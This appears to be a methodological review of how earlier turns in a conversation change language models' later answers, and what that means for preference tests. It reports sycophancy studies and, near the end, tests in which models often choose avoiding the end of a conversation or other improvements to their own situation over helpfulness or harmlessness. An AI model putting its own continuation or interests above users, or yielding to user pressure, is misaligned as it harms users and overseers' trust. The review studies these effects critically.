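where *m* is the average value of *h* · *u* on ordinary text. Afterwards every token has the same component along *u*, so that component can't carry any information. Armstrong applied this across the band of layers in which later tokens take up the answer. It left no more than 15% of the coupling in any model, and no more than 17% when Armstrong split the pairs by the model's confidence. Removing a random direction instead left between 75% and 106% in the instruction-tuned models.

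A single direction therefore mediates most of the effect, for questions about politicians as well as chess. This is good evidence about how the first answer influences the later one, but weaker evidence that the model has a dedicated mechanism for consistency. The same direction separates Yes from No across many questions, so removing it may just erase the record of the first answer. In that case, the coupling would disappear regardless of how the model would have used that record.

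The side effects fit this reading. Even the mildest form of the ablation, which left the first token of the conversation alone, changed some answers to questions asked on their own. Sixteen of the 19 instruction-tuned models gave the same answer at least 90% of the time, but Qwen2.5-0.5B did so 78% of the time, Qwen3-4B 66% and Qwen3-1.7B 60%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no.

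Leaving the first token alone mattered because many attention heads concentrate on it. When Armstrong ablated every token, Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to 15 times normal. When the first token was spared, perplexity rose by only 10% in that model and by at most 1.3% in the other 18. Still, a researcher who wants standalone answers has little reason to intervene on the model's internals, since fresh contexts provide such answers even for models whose weights are not public.

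### Size, training and the system prompt

How the first answer affects the second depends on the size of the model. Armstrong ranked the attention heads by their contribution to the coupling, then copied the outputs of the top ten from the "Yes" version into the "No" version. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, this reproduced 100% or more of the coupling, which is possible because other heads have the opposite effect. The top ten heads accounted for 41–79% of the coupling in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only 28–40% in the two largest. In Qwen2.5, the effect itself fell much less with size, from an average change in probability of 0.14 in the smallest version to 0.12 in the 72-billion-parameter version.

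To find out what determines the sign of the coupling, Armstrong added a fixed step along the shared direction and recorded which way the second answer moved. This response predicted the coupling in 19 of the 20 models, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.95. How far the first question had shifted the model along that direction predicted almost nothing. The sign therefore depends mainly on how the second answer responds to a given step, and much less on the strength of the earlier commitment.

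Instruction tuning changes that response. The table compares the three base models with tuned versions. The last column gives the share of questions for which a step toward Yes moved the answer toward No.

| Model | Change in probability of Yes | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions that respond negatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.15 | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 0.09 | 48% | 49% |
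| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.09 | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 0.09 | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 0.07 | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 0.17 | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, tuned | 0.17 | 12% | 96% |

All three base models tended to repeat a Yes, and tuning weakened or reversed that tendency in each case. The effect of tuning depends heavily on the particular training, as the last three rows show. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 are built on the same base model, but they respond to an earlier answer in nearly opposite ways.

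The system prompt can have an equally large effect. Armstrong repeated the test on six models after changing the role in the system prompt from a survey respondent to a helpful assistant. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%, and the ten attention heads that had mattered most under the survey prompt pushed the answers in the opposite direction. In the other five models, the share changed by 2 to 17 percentage points.

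This makes it risky to estimate carry-over once and subtract it from the results of a preference test, because an estimate from a survey-style prompt could have the wrong sign for the same model in its usual role as an assistant. Changing the answer words made less difference to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. When it judged statements as True or False, still as a survey respondent, coupling was positive for 18% of pairs.

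Armstrong's design gains precision by giving up some realism. The model did not write the first answer itself, and an inserted Yes may have an unusual effect on a model that would almost certainly have said No. Each conversation had only two questions, both binary, and Armstrong switched off the step-by-step reasoning that the Qwen3 models can do before answering. None of the questions asked the model to choose between two options, as a pairwise query does. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

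### Showing or hiding the model's own choice

Asking the same question again tests more directly whether a model sticks to a choice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) let models answer freely and then controlled whether the models could see those answers.

Researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two options for a city's latitude. In a second turn, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It also received advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was replaced by "xx", and came with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The model then gave a final answer. The researchers tested 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

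Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. After contradictory advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. The comparison is clearest when the advice was hidden, because the model then had nothing new to consider. In that condition, it never changed a visible answer but changed a hidden one about 12% of the time, judging from the other averages. A researcher who asked twice in one conversation would therefore have found perfect consistency, and the choices would have looked more settled than they were.

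Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer. The researchers calculated confidence from the model's raw scores, rescaled to match accuracy as closely as possible, and compared it with that of an ideal observer that applies Bayes' rule. With the advice hidden, confidence was almost exactly right when the first answer was also hidden (an average error of 0.001), but too high by 0.21 when the answer was visible.

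The ideal observer is a fair standard here. Suppose the model gives option b a well-calibrated probability of 0.75 and then answers b. The answer came from the same question and the same weights, so it adds no information about the city, and the probability should stay at 0.75.

Three further experiments tested possible causes. To check whether the model was simply copying its earlier answer, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the inserted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own visible answers 8.8% of the time, so it was clearly still using the question. But it could hardly have been unsure which number was even, and copying might play a larger part when a choice is close, as it often is in a preference test.

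Another possible explanation was that anything written in the context outweighs what the model learned in training. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the relevant facts were also in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when its earlier answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

In the third experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and the model changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. A model's tendency to stick to a choice evidently depends on whether the conversation presents that choice as its own.

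GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, also stuck to visible answers more than to hidden ones. The design is less clean than Armstrong's in one respect, because the wording of the second prompt changed along with the answer's visibility. The models were told either that the original answer was visible above or that "xx" had replaced it. Hiding the answer also isn't the same as using a fresh context, since the context still shows that the model was asked before.

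The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments asked different kinds of follow-up question. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the same question, so a model that stuck to its answer would give it again. Armstrong asked a different question, and an earlier Yes doesn't imply one particular answer to it. In a preference test, repeating a pair of options resembles Kumaran's experiment, and presenting a new pair that shares one option resembles Armstrong's. The same conversation could therefore make repeated choices look more stable than they are and shift other choices in either direction.

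### Opinions after writing an essay

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o first write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution, and then rate Putin on four seven-point scales. The method comes from research on cognitive dissonance, in which people often shift their opinions toward a position they have just argued for. The researchers told GPT-4o that the ratings were an unrelated task and to answer from its broad knowledge rather than from the essay.

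In the first study, with 50 conversations per condition, the ratings still shifted in the essay's direction. The average standardized rating was 1.04 after a positive essay, 0.00 after the control and −1.03 after a negative one, where one unit is the standard deviation of all the ratings.

In people, the shift is typically larger when they feel they chose the position freely, so the second study varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice, with 150 conversations per condition. Half the prompts ordered it to write a particular essay. The other half said it could choose, but added that one kind of essay would be more useful.

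| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between positive and negative essays was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one, so about three-quarters of the shift appeared without any suggestion of choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may arise because positive text makes a language model more likely to produce further positive text. They argue that the remainder mimics a human drive for consistency and points to a functional analog of a self, though not to consciousness. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain the larger gap with a choice.

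The reported effects are far larger than those usually found in people, but they are measured relative to the spread of answers within each condition. Repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people would, so the same shift counts as a larger effect.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study, but in some conversations the user rather than the model supplied the essay. The ratings still moved in the direction of the essay, whether the test was run in the chat interface, through the API or with the whole exchange pasted into one message. They conclude that sensitivity to context is enough to explain the shift.

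That is a strong objection to reading the basic shift as self-consistency, but it doesn't address the effect of choice, which Cummins and colleagues did not test. About choice, they argue only that small changes in a prompt often have large and unintuitive effects, and that nothing shows this change is different. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidate the evidence against them.

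Who wrote the earlier text seemed to determine the result in the latitude experiment but not here. The most likely reason is that an essay contains several hundred words of praise or criticism, which can influence a rating whoever wrote them, while a bare "b" contains none. Carry-over in preference tests can therefore come from material the model never chose. A conversation in which the user has just described the pleasures of poetry could shift a later choice between a poem and a program as much as the model's own earlier answer could.

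### Why an earlier answer has an effect

Researchers first noticed the problem in factual errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions on which the models often committed to a wrong answer and then defended it with a false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. The models had the knowledge to reject the claims, but made them because of the answer already in the context.

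*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) later found a similar pattern within longer responses. Models were more likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor that rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models grew. Topic explains part of this, because a model makes more errors about subjects it knows poorly. Among responses that contained both kinds of claim, the factor ranged from 1.08 to 1.71. Those responses still differ in difficulty, so this is weaker evidence for carry-over than an experiment that changes only the earlier text.

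One explanation relies only on word associations. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), earlier text strengthens the associations that lead to a particular continuation, as a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. This fits the essay results well, including those with a borrowed essay. It fits the latitude experiment less well, because the same answer stopped having an effect there once the prompt attributed it to another model.

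Imitation explains that result better. Models learn from text in which one speaker's statements are usually consistent, while two speakers often disagree. Predicting such text well requires keeping track of who said what. Lehr and colleagues similarly think GPT-4o picked up the pattern from human language. Imitation would also explain why base models show coupling before they are trained as assistants. But imitating consistent speakers can't explain everything Armstrong found. A survey respondent and a helpful assistant should both be consistent about chess, yet switching between these roles reversed the direction of most of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's shifts.

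Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence behind it. A person who has forgotten their reasons might reasonably trust an old answer in their own handwriting, but this argument is weaker for a model that can process the same question again with the same weights. The model also weighed evidence poorly in general. With its first answer hidden, it changed its answer after contradictory advice more than half the time whenever its initial confidence was below about 0.77, even when the prompt said that the advice was right only 50% of the time, which makes it worthless on a question with two options.

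The evidence account is more convincing when the earlier answer reveals something about the character the model is playing, as in the survey of chess opinions. A preference test might work the same way if training has left the model's character partly undetermined. After the model picks a poem over a program, the most probable continuation may be what an assistant who likes poems would write. Carry-over could produce the misleading consistency described earlier in this way, though none of these experiments tested it directly.

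The base models already showed carry-over, so post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, can't be its origin, though post-training does seem to determine much of the effect's direction. Kumaran and colleagues also suspect that training on human feedback makes models too deferential to contradiction, but they did not compare models with and without it. Armstrong compared models before and after post-training, but used only three base models, and the tuned versions differ from them in too many ways to show which part of the training was responsible.

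## Experiments that compare one conversation with fresh ones

Armstrong's coupling measures the effect of the model's earlier answer but not that of the earlier question. Comparing a whole conversation with a fresh context captures both effects, along with anything else the conversation adds to the prompt.

### Stated intentions and later behavior

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated intentions predict its behavior. They gave 11 models questionnaires based on the theory of planned behavior, which holds that attitudes, perceived social pressure and a sense of control shape people's intentions, which in turn predict what they do. The items were specific to the task that followed. Before a card game, for example, a model rated how strongly it intended to flip cards carefully.

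The card game measured risk-taking. The sycophancy task was adapted from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which one person faces a unanimous majority. For honesty, the model stated its confidence in two stages, and for implicit bias it took a version of the implicit association test, which tests for stereotyped associations. Each questionnaire covered one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. With two policies, three temperatures, three random seeds and three system prompts, each model completed each task 54 times.

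In one condition, the questionnaire and the task shared a thread, so the model's answers were still in its context when it did the task. In the other, the task ran in a separate call with the same settings but without the questionnaire in its context. The table gives correlations averaged over the models. The first two columns of figures show how well self-reports predicted behavior, and the last two show how closely each measure matched across the two conditions.

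| Task | Self-report and behavior, one thread | Self-report and behavior, separate calls | Self-reports, between conditions | Behavior, between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Separating the calls removed the link for sycophancy but preserved most of the link for honesty. The changes for risk-taking and implicit bias were within the margin of error. The negative figures for implicit bias mean that a model tended to make more stereotyped choices in runs where it reported a stronger intention to avoid them.

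The last two columns suggest that the link for sycophancy disappeared because the models behaved differently, rather than because they described themselves differently. Self-reports about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two conditions, but sycophantic behavior in one condition did not predict it in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had primed the behavior. Models tended to adopt whichever policy the questionnaire asked about, without being instructed to.

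This explanation fits some models better than others. For DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 235B, the correlation between sycophantic behavior in the two conditions was between −0.89 and −0.96. The overall correlation was −0.02, so if all 11 models counted equally, the other eight averaged about 0.3. Sycophantic behavior therefore reversed in some models and partly persisted in others. The explanation also doesn't fit risk-taking, where self-reports were less stable than behavior.

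When the researchers pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a significantly positive correlation in separate calls. Claude 4.5 Haiku's correlation fell slightly, from 0.75 in one thread to 0.65 in separate calls, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen 235B looked almost as consistent as Claude 4.5 Haiku in one thread, with a correlation of 0.72, but its correlation fell to −0.14 in separate calls.

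Preference tests can have the same problem. If a model says it prefers poems to programs and then chooses a poem in the same conversation, the choice may only reflect the earlier statement. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for tests meant to predict how a deployed model will behave. Even then, a correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate calls doesn't prove that the model has a stable disposition. The two calls shared one of three system prompts, so differences among the prompts could have changed the self-reports and the behavior together.

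Even when the questionnaire and the tasks shared a thread, scores on the Big Five, which measures broad personality traits, barely predicted risk-taking, sycophancy or honesty, with correlations of at most 0.07. Earlier text probably has to concern the later task to affect it much.

The researchers also gave the models character descriptions to try to make them more consistent. Self-reports became more stable between conditions in 75% of model-task combinations, but no model that had lost the link between its self-reports and its behavior regained it. In a preference test, a detailed character could likewise make stated preferences more repeatable without making them better predictors of the model's choices.

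### A repeated question under pressure

Carry-over can also push a model away from its earlier answers. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, asked seven models to make 27 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The questions come from a standard test of delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait. The usual formula is

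value today = amount / (1 + *k* × days of delay),

where *k* is the discount rate. A higher *k* means less patience.

Each question has a value of *k* at which the two rewards are worth the same. For $54 today or $55 in 117 days, that *k* is about 0.00016, so all but the most patient respondents take the $54. For $11 today or $30 in seven days, it is about 0.25, so only a very impatient respondent takes the $11. A respondent's estimated *k* is the value that best fits all 27 choices.

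The models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and each completed the questionnaire 30 times per condition. Ozer and Nti randomized the order of the questions and presented the immediate reward as option A in half of the runs. They also multiplied the sums by 1.3 in half of the runs, in case the models had memorized answers to the published test.

All seven models were patient at baseline. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it was under pressure raised *k* 2.8-fold. When the same sentence followed a completed questionnaire in the same conversation, *k* rose 12.6-fold. For a model with a baseline *k* of 0.001, $100 in 30 days is worth about $97 today. It is worth about $92 after a 2.8-fold increase and about $73 after a 12.6-fold increase.

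The larger effect was also widespread, with choices shifting toward the immediate rewards in 87% of the 209 paired conversations and the other way in 1.4%. But in fresh conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not become less patient under pressure. A researcher who tested the models only with a follow-up would have judged their patience much more fragile.

Ozer and Nti suggest that this result occurs because a model treats a repeated question as a request to answer differently. The result can't be explained by models copying some of their earlier answers, because that would have kept *k* closer to its baseline in the follow-up than in a fresh conversation.

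A more specific explanation is the wording of the follow-up, which asked for the model's "honest responses for the same questions" and so implied that the earlier responses were not honest. A fresh conversation has no earlier responses to cast doubt on. The experiment also had no condition that repeated the questions without mentioning pressure, so it can't isolate the effect of repetition. In the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer when it could see that answer and was asked again without new advice.

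A further condition shows that balancing the options doesn't always remove the effect of a preference for a letter. Ozer and Nti described repeated failure and criticism in a fresh conversation without using the word "pressure". This raised *k* 1.4-fold. When they excluded runs in which the model had given the same letter to every question, the increase fell to 1.1-fold and was no longer statistically significant. A model that always answers A gets the highest possible *k* when A is the immediate reward and the lowest when A is the delayed one. On a logarithmic scale, these average to about 0.006. The models' median baselines were no higher than that, so always answering A tended to make them look less patient.

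### The same last message without its history

Everyday conversations show how much a reply can depend on what came before it. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used 180 conversations between people and AI systems, half from commercial data and half from the public dataset PRISM. GPT-5.4 mini answered the last message of each conversation once with the full history and once without it.

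Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do, such as by recommending something different. Differences in tone or detail didn't count. The answers differed this much in 44.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%). This figure is weighted because PRISM supplied half of the sample but 72% of the eligible conversations. The rate was 68.5% for the commercial conversations and 35.4% for PRISM.

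Tannenbaum assigned the labels at random to keep the judge from favoring an answer because of its label. The judge then reassessed 48 of the cases with the answers in a different order and reached the same decision in 91.7% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83. The order of the answers therefore had little effect on the main result. But the same model made both sets of judgments and no people checked them, so the test would not reveal an error that the judge made consistently.

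The model also answered only once per version. Some answers would have differed even if it had seen the full history both times, so the 44.7% includes random variation. A third version gives firmer evidence that the history mattered. It replaced the history with a summary of at most 160 words, written by a model that had not seen the last message, and the rate of material differences fell to 30.8%. Random variation affects both rates, so it is unlikely to explain the drop of 13.9 percentage points (confidence interval 4.9 to 24.1).

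The judge rated the answers based on summaries almost as highly as those based on the full history. When there are two good options, a model can recommend either and satisfy the user equally well, so the quality of an answer is weak evidence of whether the history changed the choice. This also applies to preference tests, because neither answer is wrong.

These rates aren't reliable estimates of carry-over in preference tests, because a fresh context gives a standalone answer only if the query states everything the model needs to know. "Would you rather write a poem or fix a program?" does this, but a last message such as "Which one would you choose?" makes no sense without the history that lists the options.

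### Questionnaires with many items

Most preference tests ask far more than two questions, and the number of questions can change the answers even when their order doesn't. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of up to 20, with a new context for each batch. With 20 items per batch instead of one, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, organized, open and agreeable, and as less anxious. The average change over the five traits was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.2 times the standard deviation of human scores.

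The models shifted in this way even when they saw no earlier answers. When the prompt contained one item but announced a personality survey, GPT-4's scores moved about as far as they did in batches of five. Salecha and colleagues conclude that models infer the purpose of the test from the other items and then give more socially desirable answers. Given five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey with over 90% accuracy. Reversing the wording of every item roughly halved the effect, so a tendency to agree with any statement can't explain all of it.

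Randomizing the order of the items made little difference to the bias. That would be expected if the presence of other items causes it, because an item in a batch of 20 has 19 neighbors in any order. Each batch had a fresh context, but only the batches of one gave standalone answers. These models are several generations old, so the shifts may differ in size today, but the same problem could affect a current test that puts many pairs of options into one prompt.

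*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared asking questions in isolation with asking them in a continuing conversation. It gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire three times under slightly different conditions, and counted how many items received the same score all three times. When the order of the answer options changed between runs, keeping the conversation history raised the share of items with matching scores for every model. The share rose from 45% to 91% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 12% to 59% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only from 33% to 36% for Llama 3.3 70B.

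A researcher who checked for option order effects within one conversation would therefore have found smaller ones than in fresh contexts, and might have concluded that the answers were more trustworthy. But keeping the history changed the models' answers from those they gave to the same items in isolation. It also changed their personality profiles, most of all for the two GPT models, whose agreement had risen the most. When Sandhan and colleagues varied the instructions instead of the option order, keeping the history lowered GPT-4-Turbo's agreement from 53% to 33%.

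They then rewrote the history so that the model appeared to have answered C, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", to every earlier item. The models normally chose C for only two or three of the 120 items. With the altered history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for 30 to 35, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. The result shows strong copying, but it doesn't show whether the models copied the letter, its place in the middle of the list or the neutral opinion.

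The two models that copied completely also produced different profiles when the researchers grouped the items by trait than when they mixed them. The profiles of the two GPT models stayed about the same in both orders, even though they had moved furthest from the standalone profiles. A stable result under different question orders therefore does not rule out carry-over.

Sandhan and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping the history, because people usually talk to models over many turns. As evidence, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters and compared the resulting profiles with human ratings of those characters. Keeping the history reduced the average error from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo. Random answers had an average error of 8.21. The improvement is small, and it concerns how well a model imitates a known character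 rather than what the model itself prefers. A history of personality items also does not represent users' conversations well.

### When an average fits neither question order

A housing experiment shows that balancing question order can produce a result that neither order gives alone. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models answer a survey about affordable housing as simulated respondents. Each respondent had a political party and either rented, had a mortgage or owned a home outright. In each conversation, the model rated its support for two projects, one an eighth of a mile away and the other two miles away, on a scale from 1 to 4. Each model had 720 conversations, half starting with the near project and half with the far one.

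Among 843 human respondents, support was lower for the near project, and the drop was 0.285 points larger for owners than for renters. Qwen 2.5 14B's difference of 0.242 points was the closest to this, and the only one within the margin that Cai and colleagues had set in advance for a match.

Qwen 2.5 14B's result depended heavily on the order. The researchers count a larger drop among owners as a negative difference. The difference was −0.242 overall, and it was 0.367 points higher when the near project came first than when the far project did. Since the two orders were equally common, the difference must have been about −0.06 with the near project first and about −0.43 with the far project first. Both figures are much further from the human result of −0.285 than the average is.

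Order had an even larger effect on some models' overall response to distance. Qwen 2.5 7B appeared to ignore distance, since its support for the two projects differed by only 0.029 points on average. But changing the order shifted that difference by 0.897 points, so the model must have favored the near project by almost half a point in one order and the far project by about 0.4 in the other.

Among people, the order had no detectable effect on the difference between owners and renters. It had a statistically significant effect in four of the models, with shifts of 0.367 points for both Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, 0.163 for Mistral 7B and 0.100 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers didn't test whether the models were more sensitive to order than the people were, so the contrast is only suggestive.

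As in the repetition model, a researcher could avoid carry-over between the two projects by using only the ratings of whichever project came first in each conversation. This would discard half the ratings, and the researcher could no longer compare the two projects within a conversation.

Cai and colleagues also varied what came before the housing questions. For Qwen 2.5 14B, adding ten questions from the original survey and a short block of true-or-false questions about housing shifted the difference in support between the near and far projects by 0.289 points in favor of the near one. They couldn't measure the effect for Mistral 7B, because the model completed only 171 of 720 conversations. Only 29 of the 180 matched sets had usable answers in all four versions, and all 29 simulated Democrats, so dropping the failed conversations would have reduced a comparison of three political groups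 to Democrats alone.

### What else changes with the history

If a model answers a question differently in a conversation than in a fresh context, something in the conversation affected the answer. The cause may not be the model's earlier answers, because other things also differ between the two contexts.

| Comparison | Repeated question | Added text | Added cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocielnik and colleagues: one thread or separate calls | No | A questionnaire and its answers | The policy in the questionnaire |
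| Ozer and Nti: follow-up or fresh conversation | Yes | All 27 questions and answers | An implied doubt about the first answers |
| Tannenbaum: full history or last message | Not by design | The rest of the chat | The user's goals and limits |
| Salecha and colleagues: 20 items or one | No | 19 other items and the answers so far | Signs of a personality test |
| Sandhan and colleagues: history or isolated items | No, but many similar ones | Up to 119 questions and answers | Signs of a personality test |
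| Cai and colleagues: near or far project first | Yes, at a different distance | The questions about the other project | A contrast between the distances |

In every row except the last, conversations with more history are also longer. In the last row, the whole conversation stays about the same length, but whichever project comes second has more text before it. An unrelated conversation of the same length would show how much of an effect comes from length alone. Armstrong avoided the problem by changing a single token.

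*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* describes a way to isolate the user's cue. The researchers replayed a transcript with a question, the model's answer and a request to answer again. One version also contained a line in which the user disagreed. The control omitted only that line, so both versions had the same history and repeated question, and almost the same length.

When the user asked again without disagreeing, the models changed their verdicts on moral questions much less often than if they had answered in a fresh conversation each time. Disagreement made them change more often, but how much depended on the wording. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control, but a mild challenge that offered no opposing view added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the mild challenge had the larger effect,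 adding 22 points, compared with 13 for the stated opposite view.

These results make it less likely that repetition alone caused the 12.6-fold rise in Ozer and Nti's experiment, although models might treat choices about money differently from moral verdicts. A direct test would give a model the 27 choices twice in one conversation, replacing the sentence about pressure with a neutral request to answer again.

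## How published preference tests on language models handle order

Published preference tests differ in which of these effects they control and in how fully they describe their controls. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports two tests. One ranks tasks by how often models choose them. In the other, models choose between improvements to their own situation and being helpful or harmless. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose a task and then start work on it. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, embedded the same choices in different writing jobs, such as a news article or a Reddit post.

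| Test | Conversation | Option order | Labels | Wordings | Repeats per pair | Summary of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Six framings | Not stated | Elo scores from 50 rounds |
| Anthropic, trade-offs | Not stated | Varied | Not stated | Several per option, in four framings | 30 | Percentages and a flip rate |
| Wang and colleagues, questions and jobs | One pair per prompt | Random | A always first | One template each | 1 | Bradley–Terry with a position term |
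| Trhlik and colleagues, countries | One pair per prompt | Both orders | A and B | Five contexts | 20 per order | Wins minus losses |
| Trhlik and colleagues, outcomes | One pair per prompt | Both orders | A and B | Five contexts | 10 per order | Thurstonian utilities |

Anthropic probably used a new conversation for each pair of tasks, because the models had to complete the tasks they chose and the finished work would soon have filled a shared context. The trade-offs needed only short answers, so several could have shared a conversation.

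Using a fresh context could greatly affect the result for one of the trade-offs. On average, five models chose avoiding the end of the current conversation over a minor act of helpfulness only 27% of the time. In a fresh context, the conversation consists of a single question, so a model would lose little if it ended. Avoiding the end might be worth more after a long exchange.

### A flip rate of 8%

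The trade-offs came from automated interviews in which Claude Mythos Preview suggested changes to its situation. For each suggestion, Anthropic wrote a scenario in which the company made the change, then reworded the scenario six times. The alternatives were situations in which Claude was helpful or harmless to a minor, moderate or high degree. Minor helpfulness might be saving a user several hours of work, and minor harmlessness might be refusing to write an insulting message. Each combination of kind and degree had six scenarios, with five rewordings of each.

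Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, then measured how often the answers disagreed with the model's majority answer. This flip rate was 8% for Mythos Preview and under 24% for every model, and newer models tended to be more consistent.

A model that answered at random would have a flip rate of about 43%, because random answers rarely split evenly. If each order appeared 15 times, a model that always chose the first option would have a flip rate of 50%, so Mythos Preview could have chosen purely by position in at most 16% of the trade-offs, and only if it never flipped on the others. For a model with a flip rate of 24%, the limit would be 48%. Both limits would be higher if one order was more common, and Anthropic doesn't say how often each order appeared.

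The flip rate also depends on how lopsided the choices are. Mythos Preview chose to improve its own situation over a minor act of harmlessness only 12% of the time, so its flip rate on those choices could not have exceeded 12%. If the average includes many comparisons with preventing serious harm, most of those comparisons may have been easy. The same model could have a much higher flip rate on closer choices.

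A flip can come from the wording, the order of the options or random sampling, and the published figure combines all three. An 8% flip rate is therefore good evidence that none of them often changed the answer, but it doesn't measure the effect of option order alone.

### One sentence about who is asking

Anthropic also ran all the trade-offs under different framings. In the neutral framing, Anthropic asked only which situation the model would prefer. The default framing began with "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team". Another added a note that models may undervalue their own welfare because of their training. The table shows how often each model chose the improvement to its situation over a minor act of helpfulness.

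| Model | Neutral | Welfare team | Note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

Anthropic gives inconsistent figures for Mythos Preview. It first reports the model's rate under the welfare-team framing as 83%, but on the next page puts it at 91% and says that it "rises to 83%" with the note about training. The table uses 83% for the welfare-team framing and 91% with the note, on the assumption that the later passage swapped the two numbers. This fits the other two models, which both have higher rates with the note than under the welfare-team framing. It also fits Anthropic's statement that the models rank in the same order under every framing, which would be false if Mythos Preview scored 83% with the note and Opus 4.6 scored 90%.

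Mentioning the welfare team raised Mythos Preview's rate by 24 percentage points and Opus 4.6's by 33, enough to reverse Opus 4.6's overall preference. The flip rate can stay low despite these shifts because the sentence about the team is the same in all 30 versions of a question, so it shifts the answers together and they still agree with one another. A low flip rate therefore shows that a preference is stable under the variations the researchers tried, but not that it is independent of the prompt.

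It isn't obvious which framing gives the best measurement. Mentioning a welfare team might indicate to the model that its answer could have consequences, which would be a reason to take the question seriously, but it might also hint at the answer the team hopes to hear. Anthropic accepts that the absolute rates reflect both the model and the context of the question. The ranking of the three models is more robust, though Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 are only one to three points apart under two of the framings.

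### Ranking 3,600 tasks

For the task test, Anthropic had a language model write 3,600 task descriptions. It based 3,170 of them on real usage, and the rest covered unusual cases, such as harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose its own topic. The models being tested received two tasks at a time and completed the one they preferred.

Anthropic chose the pairs through a 50-round Swiss tournament, in which each round matches tasks with similar results so far. If every task appeared once per round, the test used 90,000 comparisons, about 1.4% of the 6.5 million possible pairs. Swiss pairing avoids wasting comparisons on pairs with a predictable winner, but it concentrates them on close choices, which position affects most.

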